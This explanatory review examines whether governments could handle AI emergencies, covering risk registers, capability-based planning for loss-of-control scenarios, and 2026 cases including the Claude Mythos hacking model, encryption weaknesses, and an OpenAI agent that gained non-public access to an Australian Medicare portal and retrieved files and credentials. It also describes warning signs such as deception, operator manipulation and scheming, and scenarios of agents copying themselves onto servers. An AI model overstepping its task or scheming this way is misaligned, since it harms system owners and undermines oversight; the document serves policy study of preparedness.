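Unlike a score, a written review can explain its reasoning. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) drew on about 300 publications to examine whether Europe is ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. The review comes from two research organisations, RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations.

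Negele and colleagues judge Europe's preparedness by whether governments can monitor frontier AI, how strong Europe's position in the AI industry is, and whether its policies are coherent and well funded. They conclude that Europe falls short on all three, with limited awareness of frontier AI progress and fragmented policies both in EU institutions and among member states.

Negele and colleagues use "awareness" to mean that institutions can follow AI developments for themselves. Some of Europe's leaders talk about rapid progress, but that doesn't show that they have staff who could check the forecasts they repeat. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026.

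Their second criterion is less relevant to emergencies. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. This weakens Europe's bargaining position and its economy, but a country with no AI industry can still repair its hospitals' software and rehearse for an attack. The core review covered only publications in English, which limits a study of a continent where most governments work in other languages.

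Negele and colleagues recommend that the Commission's president order an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled partly on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can support international stability. Such a report could give 27 governments a shared picture of the problem, but it would not supply the missing legal powers and response teams.

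### What the authors stand to gain

All of these assessments come from people with some interest in the outcome. Oxford Insights' chief executive writes that the firm has supported many governments in their work on AI, and the firm invites countries to submit evidence for the next edition of its index. The governments it ranks are therefore also its readers and, in some cases, its partners. This gives the firm a reason to be encouraging, and the 2025 index often praises countries' progress.

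The *Global Index for AI Safety*, published under the name of Yi Zeng, director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, ranks China third. A broader index that Zeng co-wrote, the *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), ranks China first, with 70.1 points to the United States' 69.9. The IMF, by comparison, ranked China 29th. This pattern is consistent with national bias but doesn't establish it. Iida and colleagues, who have no obvious reason to flatter China, believe their own index understates China's abilities because so little information is public.

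Zeng also co-leads the World Internet Conference's group with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The group's contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, which new AI rules would affect. Its report recommends the conference as a place for countries to exchange experience. The published criteria for each tier are a partial safeguard, because readers can redo the checks.

Levy Yeyati criticises other people's indexes and proposes his own, which the Inter-American Development Bank would help to pilot. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations want the Commission to order a report to which they would be natural contributors. Their criticisms may still be right, but these interests are a reason to judge the criticisms separately from the proposals.

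### Can an index measure a lag?

Country rankings compare governments with one another, so if AI outpaced all of them equally, every country would keep its place. They don't include the dates needed to measure a lag, such as the eighteen days the US regulator took to respond to the fake Biden calls.

Comparing successive editions doesn't solve this, because the index can change along with the countries. China rose in the Oxford index from 23rd in 2024 to eighth in 2025, but the 2025 edition had a new research question and new pillars, so the ranks don't show how much of the rise came from changes in China. The World Internet Conference plans an annual series, which could show how long countries take to close a gap, such as a missing duty to report incidents, if it repeats the same 130 checks. The results would still be somewhat out of date, since the group's first assessment, published in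 November 2026, stopped collecting evidence on 31 August.

These assessments provide the strongest evidence about readiness when they find that an arrangement is missing. If a country has no channel for reporting AI incidents, a warning will reach the right official only through luck or personal contacts. An arrangement that exists on paper is much weaker evidence of readiness, because the agency named in a plan may have nobody on duty or may lack technical staff, a gap the UN's scientific panel has noted. Checking whether an arrangement works requires giving officials a realistic scenario and watching what they do.

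## How to test whether a government could handle an AI emergency

The first step in testing a government's readiness is choosing which emergencies to test it on. Many governments keep a list of possible emergencies, called a risk register, which ranks them by likelihood and impact. An emergency that isn't on the list may get no plan, budget or rehearsal, and AI emergencies are unusually easy to leave off.

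### How a risk register works

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. For each risk, one ministry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that is still plausible, and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Panels of experts challenge the scores. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a future pandemic 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a 5–25% chance within five years.

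The register lists 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, and the common scale helps planners compare a flood with a terrorist attack. The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, so it doesn't need to predict every cause. A hospital's generator, for example, works whether a storm or a hacker has cut the power. If an AI emergency caused a blackout, Britain would be partly prepared for it even if it had never planned for AI.

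### Why AI may drop off the list

Mengesha and colleagues object that the British assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. Under an older description of the method, released by the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk was included only if it could credibly occur within two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. For deliberate attacks, officials could instead show that someone had the intent and ability to attack and that Britain was vulnerable.

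The UK Government now applies the two-year limit only to malicious risks, because attackers' methods change faster. It looked five years ahead in 2015, later shortened the horizon to two years, and has since returned to five for non-malicious risks. An AI system that escaped its developer's control by accident would presumably get the five-year horizon.

The likelihood floor also may not exclude severe AI risks, since some forecasts put them well above 1 in 100,000. A bigger obstacle is that officials may not accept such forecasts as evidence. The older method let them leave out a risk if there wasn't enough evidence to assess it, which could rule out almost any emergency that has never happened. Suppose experts put the chance of a serious loss-of-control incident, in which people can't readily stop or correct an AI system, anywhere from 0.01% to 10% over five years. That range covers four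 of the register's five likelihood bands, so the risk's place in the ranking would depend mostly on which experts the ministry asked.

Britain also classes AI as a chronic risk, which, like climate change, does its damage over many years. The Cabinet Office (2023) separated chronic risks from sudden ones to make the register more useful to the people who respond to emergencies. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks. Ministers must still show how these make sudden risks worse, so AI enters the register indirectly, for instance as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier. That works for an attack on a water company, a risk the 2026 edition added, but less well for an emergency in which officials have to stop the AI system itself.

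### The right emergency in the wrong form

A government can rank a risk at the top of its register and still be unprepared for it, as Britain's pandemic planning showed. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) acknowledges that the worst-case scenario for a pandemic had been based on influenza. Planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread.

Using one scenario to represent a whole class of emergencies saves a lot of work. The older method even let officials exclude a risk because its impact resembled that of a more likely one. This makes sense only if emergencies that do similar damage need similar responses. Two diseases could kill the same number of people, but if one spreads before symptoms appear, telling sick people to stay at home will miss many of those spreading it.

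AI emergencies can differ in the same way. A developer can switch off a dangerous model that runs only on its own servers, but no company can switch off one that thousands of people have downloaded, even though the damage might be identical. The government is now reviewing its method, partly to consider multiple scenarios, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027.

### Planning for capabilities instead

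Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, an approach from defence and homeland security. Planners consider many different emergencies rather than trying to work out which is most likely. They ask what the government would need to be able to do in each one, and prepare the capabilities that prove most useful across them.

The first step is to build a library of scenarios, which planners can easily fill with whatever currently worries them. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency were about terrorism. To reduce this bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of AI emergency and three two-way distinctions for each.

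| Class of emergency | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI is concentrated or widespread | Harm is tangible or intangible | Recursive self-improvement has happened or not |
| Concentration of power | Outcome is intended or not | User is authorised or not | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| Biological harm | Outcome is intended or not | User is authorised or not | AI is concentrated or widespread |
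| Cyber harm | Outcome is intended or not | AI is concentrated or widespread | AI acts alone or a human approves |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each one, choosing the most severe if several fit. Four classes with all eight combinations filled would make 32 scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues count 28 in one place and 29 in another. They also rate each scenario's severity, S, as 1 (national), 2 (a global catastrophe) or 3 (a threat to humanity's existence).

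Next, they list 65 capabilities, each pairing a function with a target. They rate each capability in each scenario, writing down their reasons before choosing a score. Three of the ratings are yes-or-no "gates", recorded as 1 or 0, and two are three-point scales.

| Rating | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | 0 or 1 |
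| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation? | 0 or 1 |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it? | 0 or 1 |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it help? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) |
| Side effects (X) | How much harm would using it do? | 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (severe) |

If a capability isn't applicable, the raters leave the rest blank. A capability that fails the deployable gate remains an option, but the government has to build it before the emergency because it couldn't improvise it in time.

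Timing affects these ratings, because shutting down a server helps more before a model has copied itself elsewhere. So raters divide the scenario into moments and look for the earliest one when the action is needed, a well-meaning government would know to take it, and it can reach its target.

Finally, the government chooses a decision rule. One rule counts only capabilities that change the course of a crisis, and another admits only those that cost nothing but money and effort. Two more rules are "no-regret" and "insurance". A capability's no-regret score is the number of scenarios in which it is applicable, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects:

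No-regret = |{s : A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2}|

Here s stands for a scenario, the braces collect every scenario that meets the conditions, and the vertical bars count them. The insurance score counts the scenarios of at least global catastrophe in which the capability is indispensable and at least partly effective:

Insurance = |{s : N = 1, E ≥ 2, S ≥ 2}|

An invented example has three capabilities and three scenarios. In the first, an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers. In the second, criminals use AI to attack hospitals. In the third, a group uses a downloaded model on its own computers to design a pathogen. Every capability applies to every scenario except where marked.

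| Capability | Escaped agent (S = 3) | Hospital attack (S = 1) | Pathogen (S = 2) | No-regret score | Insurance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a lead agency | N = 1, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 1, E = 2, X = 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Order cloud companies to shut down servers | N = 1, E = 3, X = 2 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 3 | Not applicable | 1 | 1 |
| Cut a region off from the internet | N = 1, E = 2, X = 3 | N = 0, E = 1, X = 3 | Not applicable | 0 | 1 |

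Appointing a lead agency is useful in every scenario, so it scores highest under both the no-regret rule and the insurance rule. Shutting down servers is the most effective response to the escaped agent, but during the hospital attack it would also take patient records offline. Cutting off the internet has a no-regret score of zero because its side effects are always severe. It still earns a point under the insurance rule, which doesn't count side effects. A government that used only the insurance rule could therefore prepare measures nearly as harmful as the emergency.

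The scores also depend on which scenarios are in the library. Adding ten more hospital attacks with the same ratings would raise the lead agency's no-regret score from 3 to 13 and leave the other two unchanged. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They could give more weight to more likely scenarios, but that would require the forecasts they were trying to avoid.

### What the pilot found

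Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of their 65 capabilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13, with no realistic substitute for any of them. If that is right, closing gaps one at a time may achieve little until nearly all are closed. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time and failures were independent, the whole response would work about 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

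The pilot also suggested that governments could improvise more in some emergencies than in others. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could provide without preparation was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological harm and 36% for cyber harm. Health and cybersecurity agencies already exist, but no agency has much practice at regaining control of an AI system.

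Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most decision rules. Coordination often helps but seldom ends a crisis by itself, so it ranked lower under the one rule that counts only decisive measures. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32%.

All of this is very weak evidence. The pilot's 13 capabilities cover at most 364 of the 1,820 pairs in a full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios. The research team did the rating itself, with no more than two ratings for each capability, so we can't tell from the pilot whether independent experts would agree. Choosing the more severe scenario for each combination probably also raised the number of capabilities that looked indispensable. "Up to 12" describes the most demanding scenarios, and one scenario, about a race to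 build AGI, had no indispensable capabilities.

The pilot also did not test any actual government. The raters assumed a generally competent one, so the results describe what a government would need to do in an emergency. A separate audit would have to establish whether Britain or the United States could do it. At best, the pilot shows that a small team can carry out the procedure. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider its rankings tentative, and attribute the small sample to a shortage of people's time. They also tried using language models as raters, which would save time, but someone would first have to check the models' ratings against experts' judgements.

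They recommend that governments name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance, and check which working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators they could rely on. These are the easiest of their recommendations to carry out and don't depend much on the pilot's numbers, so governments would lose little by following them even if the pilot's rankings turn out to be wrong.

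### Official scenarios and capability tests

Britain has official scenarios for AI and an official test of its emergency capabilities, but they are largely separate. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and systems that don't act as intended pose severe risks. The other three fall in between.

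The scenarios differ along six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how secure it is and how far countries cooperate. The office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, which avoids the register's trouble with likelihood. It leaves out any policy response by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario. But the scenarios are too broad to use as drills. A water regulator could use "Take-Off" to question its long-term strategy, but not to find out whom to call in an emergency. The office encourages policy teams to write more specific scenarios for their own areas.

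Mengesha and colleagues judged that each scenario in their library could occur in at least two of these five worlds, though they describe this as a first pass. Most of the scenarios fit "Take-Off" much better than "Slow Burn", so a minister who expects AI progress to slow could reasonably give the library less attention.

The government officially tests how well it could respond to emergencies through the National Capabilities Assessment. The 2026 edition covered 23 response capabilities and was the first to have a dedicated red team, a group that looks for weaknesses. The assessment measures those capabilities against the government's reasonable worst-case scenarios. If none of those scenarios requires officials to shut down an AI system, the assessment won't test whether they could.

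Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless consider the assessment Britain's only active route to preparing for sudden AI emergencies, and suggest supplying it with AI scenarios. The assessment is internal, so outsiders would have difficulty judging the results. The Cabinet Office reports that the government is addressing the assessment's "systemic findings", but doesn't list them.

### Plans for particular emergencies

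Other groups have examined a few emergencies in much more detail. In 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness* considered how well the US federal government could handle three: a developer losing control of its AI, a foreign state stealing a model, and people using a publicly available model to make biological weapons.

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own research until its staff no longer understand the experiments. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The study recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular government interviews with employees at leading companies, and auditors based inside those companies. Once officials see the warning signs, they would have about 48 hours to halt the system's development, secure its weights (the learned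 numbers that make up a model) and bring experts together.

In the theft scenario, by contrast, nobody can recall the weights after a foreign state has copied them, so the study focuses mostly on preventing the theft. A test that looked only at emergency response would miss the need for prevention.

The study is now mainly useful as history. Part of its detection plan relied on reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also noted that the US National Preparedness Report contained no AI-related risk, but that was in 2024 and may have changed.

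RAND, an American research organisation, has concentrated on loss of control over AI. In July 2025, its report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) called for better protection of model weights and stronger safety cultures, among other measures. In October, RAND published an outline for response plans. Mengesha and colleagues praise the outline's depth but point out that it covers only one class of emergency.

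A response plan might achieve nothing in some loss-of-control incidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, governments have to invest beforehand in making society harder for the AI system to attack.

A plan also needs a trigger, which Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave out of their method. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception, manipulation of human operators, and scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Officials would still have to decide how much of this behaviour justifies an emergency response, since responding to every deceptive answer in a laboratory test would soon exhaust the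 people who have to respond.

### Powers, rehearsals and contacts

In Britain, a response plan could fail because ministers lack the legal power to carry it out. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued this in a September 2025 report. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote it, told TIME that officials might pull their levers and find them "not really attached to anything". The think tank recommended giving the government powers to demand information from AI companies and restrict access to their models in an emergency, and requiring companies to report serious incidents.

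The think tank modelled its framework on Britain's approach to biological security. As the law firm Burges Salmon summarises it in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the government should anticipate threats, prevent the known ones, rehearse its response with leading AI companies, and have strong powers to act. Shaffer Shane presents emergency powers as an alternative to regulating the models, and accepts that more dangerous models will then spread more widely than he would like. This approach may be easier to get through Parliament, but it relies more on the emergency response.

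Rehearsals can expose gaps that are hard to spot in a written plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" that RAND ran four times. Participants acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a government response. Repeating an exercise helps separate problems with the plan from the habits of one group of players.

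Britain has shown that it can rehearse on a much larger scale. Exercise PEGASUS, its largest pandemic exercise, brought ministries, devolved governments and local emergency planners together over three main days, and also involved businesses and charities. Its early findings informed a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. An AI exercise on this scale would also need model developers and cloud companies, because they control the systems that officials would want to shut down. It could show that two ministries each expect the other to take charge, but it couldn't prove that a foreign company would obey a British order in a real emergency.

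Officials also need to know the people they will have to work with. Mengesha and colleagues, citing Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), report that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, instead of beforehand. Chatham House also found that crises usually activate arrangements that already exist in some form rather than produce entirely new ones. Both findings can be true if officials start with an old agreement or institution but have to work out in a hurry who will use it.

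Chatham House wants governments to draft agreements before they need them. American negotiators had a full text for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries agreed the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and having that text ready sped up the final deal. For AI, Chatham House recommends emergency channels between governments and companies, and joint response teams of technical experts from allied countries' AI safety institutes. It also favours emergency powers that take effect automatically under agreed conditions, with courts able to check their use.

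An agreement drafted in advance can still go unused if leaders don't want to act. Chatham House believes that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only after a crisis. If so, governments will have their best chance to agree on rules in the aftermath, when they have the least time to examine them.

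## How governments responded to three AI warnings in 2026

Real warnings also test a government, although nobody controls the conditions. In 2026, officials faced a model that was unusually good at hacking, an AI agent that got into a government website, and the discovery that some of the encryption protecting the internet is weaker than experts had thought. Each time, an AI company noticed the problem before any government. The outcome then depended on the other four steps: telling the government, checking the report, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision.

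### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the week of 7 April 2026. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, the company reported that the model could find unknown software flaws, develop ways to exploit them and complete multi-step cyber tasks under controlled conditions. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and organisations, which could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

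The US government reacted within days. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell held an urgent closed-door meeting with the heads of some of the country's largest banks, according to a memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026).

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, judged the federal government "largely unprepared" despite more than a year of warning. As evidence, it noted that the White House hastily set up a task force of several agencies, that the bank meeting was impromptu, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend banks, power plants and other essential services, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

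IFP doesn't list the earlier warnings, but they are easy to find. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists found 18 real flaws, as well as many the organisers had planted. Three months later, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work.

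Officials could not have known from these warnings that a model like Mythos would arrive in April 2026, but they had good reason to decide beforehand who would test such a model and who would warn the companies at risk. The Trump administration had done some of this on paper. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre for frontier models, responsible for tracking what those models can do. The administration also planned a centre through which banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks, so that others could protect themselves. After Mythos's release, IFP was still discussing what it would take to establish it.

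The official account of the bank meeting is less dramatic than IFP's. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the bankers were already in Washington that day and Bessent took the chance to make sure they knew about the risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Under either account, the meeting is weak evidence that the government was unprepared, since a well-prepared one might also have warned the banks that week.

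A better criticism is that Bessent probably could not independently check what he told them. Ten days later, the Treasury was still among the agencies hoping to get access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The Treasury's warning presumably relied on Anthropic's own claims or on what other agencies had learned.

Some agencies could check for themselves. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 19 April that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, was using the model. The agency did so even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was in a dispute with Anthropic over what the military could use Claude for. AIChief's *Anthropic's Mythos sidesteps US cybersecurity oversight* reported that the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had the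 model too. The NSA's British counterparts had access through UK AISI.

CISA was an obvious agency to give the model to, but it still did not have access on 21 April, two weeks after the bank meeting, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It was also short of staff who could have used the model. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and that former officials feared staff cuts had left it poorly placed to respond to AI-assisted hacking. By late May, CISA was planning to hire more than 300 people.

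For some agencies, access to the model may matter less than IFP assumes. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies that they didn't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix long-neglected security basics instead, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. That advice is sensible for an agency that only has to protect its own systems, but CISA also has to tell many companies which threats to deal with first, which is harder if its staff have never seen the model.

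### Export controls without the testers

Later in 2026, the US Commerce Department used a power that British ministers lack, imposing export controls that blocked Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

However, the government made little use of its own expertise in the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to President Trump, including Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline, and the results apparently had little effect on the decision. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

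A government that can block a model but doesn't consult its testers may block one that is safe enough, or allow one that isn't. Blocking a model also weakens security if companies lose access to it while using it to fix their software.

IFP's judgement that the government was "largely unprepared" is right about coordination. The agencies that most needed access to the model did not get it, and the government's testers had little influence on the strongest measure it took. But the judgement is too harsh on the government as a whole, since banks were warned immediately and at least two departments were using the model within two weeks. IFP was also arguing for a much larger CAISI budget, and its case is stronger if the government looks unprepared.

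### The Medicare breach

In June, OpenAI was internally running an experimental model without the usual safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria, but it had trouble finding the figures. According to OpenAI's account, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises, the model then gained non-public access to a Medicare statistics portal, ran commands there and retrieved internal files. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, did not know this had happened.

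Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following three months from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal (19 June) | OpenAI has a record of the breach (12 August) | 54 days |
| OpenAI has a record of the breach | OpenAI emails Services Australia (10 September) | 29 days |
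| OpenAI emails Services Australia | Staff see the email (11 September) | About 36 hours |
| Staff see the email | They confirm the flaw (15 September) | 4 days |
| They confirm the flaw | The prime minister's office learns of the breach (about 19 September) | 4 days |

About 90% of this time passed before OpenAI told anyone at Services Australia. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for much of that period. It found the breach while reviewing old agent activity after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It emailed Services Australia four weeks later.

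OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it is better to pass on partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

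The email went to a public inbox for security tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI had more direct contacts in the Australian government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in September, but Marles said Altman did not mention the incident.

Services Australia was quicker than OpenAI, but it still took twelve days, until 22 September, to contact OpenAI for details, even though the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. An earlier audit, reported in Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*, had found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective".

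Contacting OpenAI mattered because the agency could confirm the flaw itself but had difficulty checking what the agent had done with it. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI published its account and apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), 18 days later, and by then it was reporting that the model had retrieved some credentials.

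It is uncertain whether the agent hacked the portal. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived versions of the portal and found that a March 2025 upgrade had let guests use parts of it, so the site may have permitted some of what the agent did. The Record did this analysis before OpenAI published its fuller account. As of early October, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, which could help settle the question.

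### Australia's response

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the official inquiry by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks, but that they did not suit novel incidents like this one. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

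This helps explain why the prime minister's office took nine days to hear about the email. The email described a website flaw, which cybersecurity staff handle all the time. Someone had to recognise that the important part was who had found the flaw and how.

Marles said the review made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". That may be true of ordinary attacks, but his conclusion leaves out the review's main criticism.

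On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review recommended only that officials consider a reporting duty, and it set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

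Two months after the email, Australia had a policy but no new powers. That is still quick compared with the EU's AI Act, and the delay has probably done little damage so far. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct implications of the breach as minor. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended, so another government could easily receive a similar email before Australia's law is ready.

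### Weaknesses in encryption

Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. Anyone who finds a much faster way to solve one may be able to read private messages or forge digital signatures. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption now in use.

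In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the companies say they made these findings "in recent months" and promptly reported them to the US government. They then consulted officials about what to disclose and when. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Unlike with the Medicare breach, outsiders therefore can't measure the delay between discovery and report, and have only the companies' word that they acted promptly.

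On 2 December, the NSA called for the switch to post-quantum cryptography to be sped up immediately. This encryption is designed to withstand quantum computers, and it relies on different mathematics, which the new findings don't affect. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call.

However, the official messages were confusing. The NSA's notice called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but on the same day the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

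Both could be true, because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and decode them years later. A weakness that nobody can yet exploit widely therefore still threatens information that must stay secret for decades, but it doesn't necessarily put anyone's bank account in danger this week. Officials left the public and many security experts to work this out for themselves.

On 30 November, Anthropic had announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. This added to the confusion, because within three days people heard both that AI had found a problem with the new encryption and that everyone should hurry to adopt it. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the rollout as chaotic and quotes an American official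 telling people they didn't need to hoard food.

By 5 December the message was more consistent. The companies confirmed that their findings lay behind the NSA's warning, and the White House circulated their statement alongside one from the Director of National Intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. If two of the world's leading AI companies need until then, a small hospital or water company will probably need longer. It is too early to tell how well governments will manage the switch for these smaller organisations.

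### Why the encryption warning travelled better

Despite the public confusion, the encryption warning reached officials who could understand it, and they had a recommended response ready when they made the warning public. Neither the Mythos warning nor the Medicare email went as well.

One likely reason is that governments already employ many cryptographers. The NSA has worked on codes for generations, so the companies knew whom to tell, and the people they told could assess the finding. A mathematical weakness is also unusually easy to check, because a cryptographer can follow the argument without using the model that produced it. By contrast, an agency needed access to Mythos to check its abilities, and Services Australia needed records from OpenAI to establish what the agent had done in the Medicare portal.

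The warning was specific too, at least in private. An official who knows which algorithm is weak can work out which systems use it. Mythos, by contrast, could find flaws in many kinds of software, so it was much harder to decide whom to warn and what to tell them to do. A specific warning wasn't enough in Australia, where OpenAI's email described how its model had got in but went to an inbox whose staff had no reason to expect news about a rogue AI agent.

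The existing remedy may have helped most. The US standards agency, NIST, had published its first post-quantum cryptography standards in 2024, after an eight-year public process. It was preparing for quantum computers, but the standards turned out to help against AI too. This illustrates why governments prepare for consequences that many risks share. Services Australia could also repair its portal, but no comparable standards existed for preventing AI agents from breaking into websites or for responding when they did.

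There are less flattering explanations. Reporting a flaw in widely used mathematics makes an AI company look capable and responsible, whereas OpenAI was admitting in its email to Australia that its own model had misbehaved. The companies were also dealing with their home government, which they talk to often, rather than a foreign agency. And OpenAI may have learned from the criticism it received in September.

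Three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially when they differ in so many ways. They also can't show how often warnings fail, because a warning that a company never sends, or that an official never reads, is unlikely to become public. All three cases concern computer security, where governments have specialist agencies and decades of experience, and all three began with one of two American companies. A warning about a biological weapon, or from a company with no interest in cooperating, might go much worse. None of the three cases required a decision within hours, so they show little about how these governments would cope with a fast-moving emergency.

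| | Claude Mythos | Medicare breach | Weaknesses in encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Anthropic | OpenAI, in a review of old agent activity | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Who was told | US officials, who warned the heads of large banks | Services Australia, through a public inbox | The US government |
| Who could check | The NSA, the Commerce Department and UK AISI, but not CISA at first | Services Australia could confirm the flaw, but OpenAI held records of the agent's actions | Government cryptographers |
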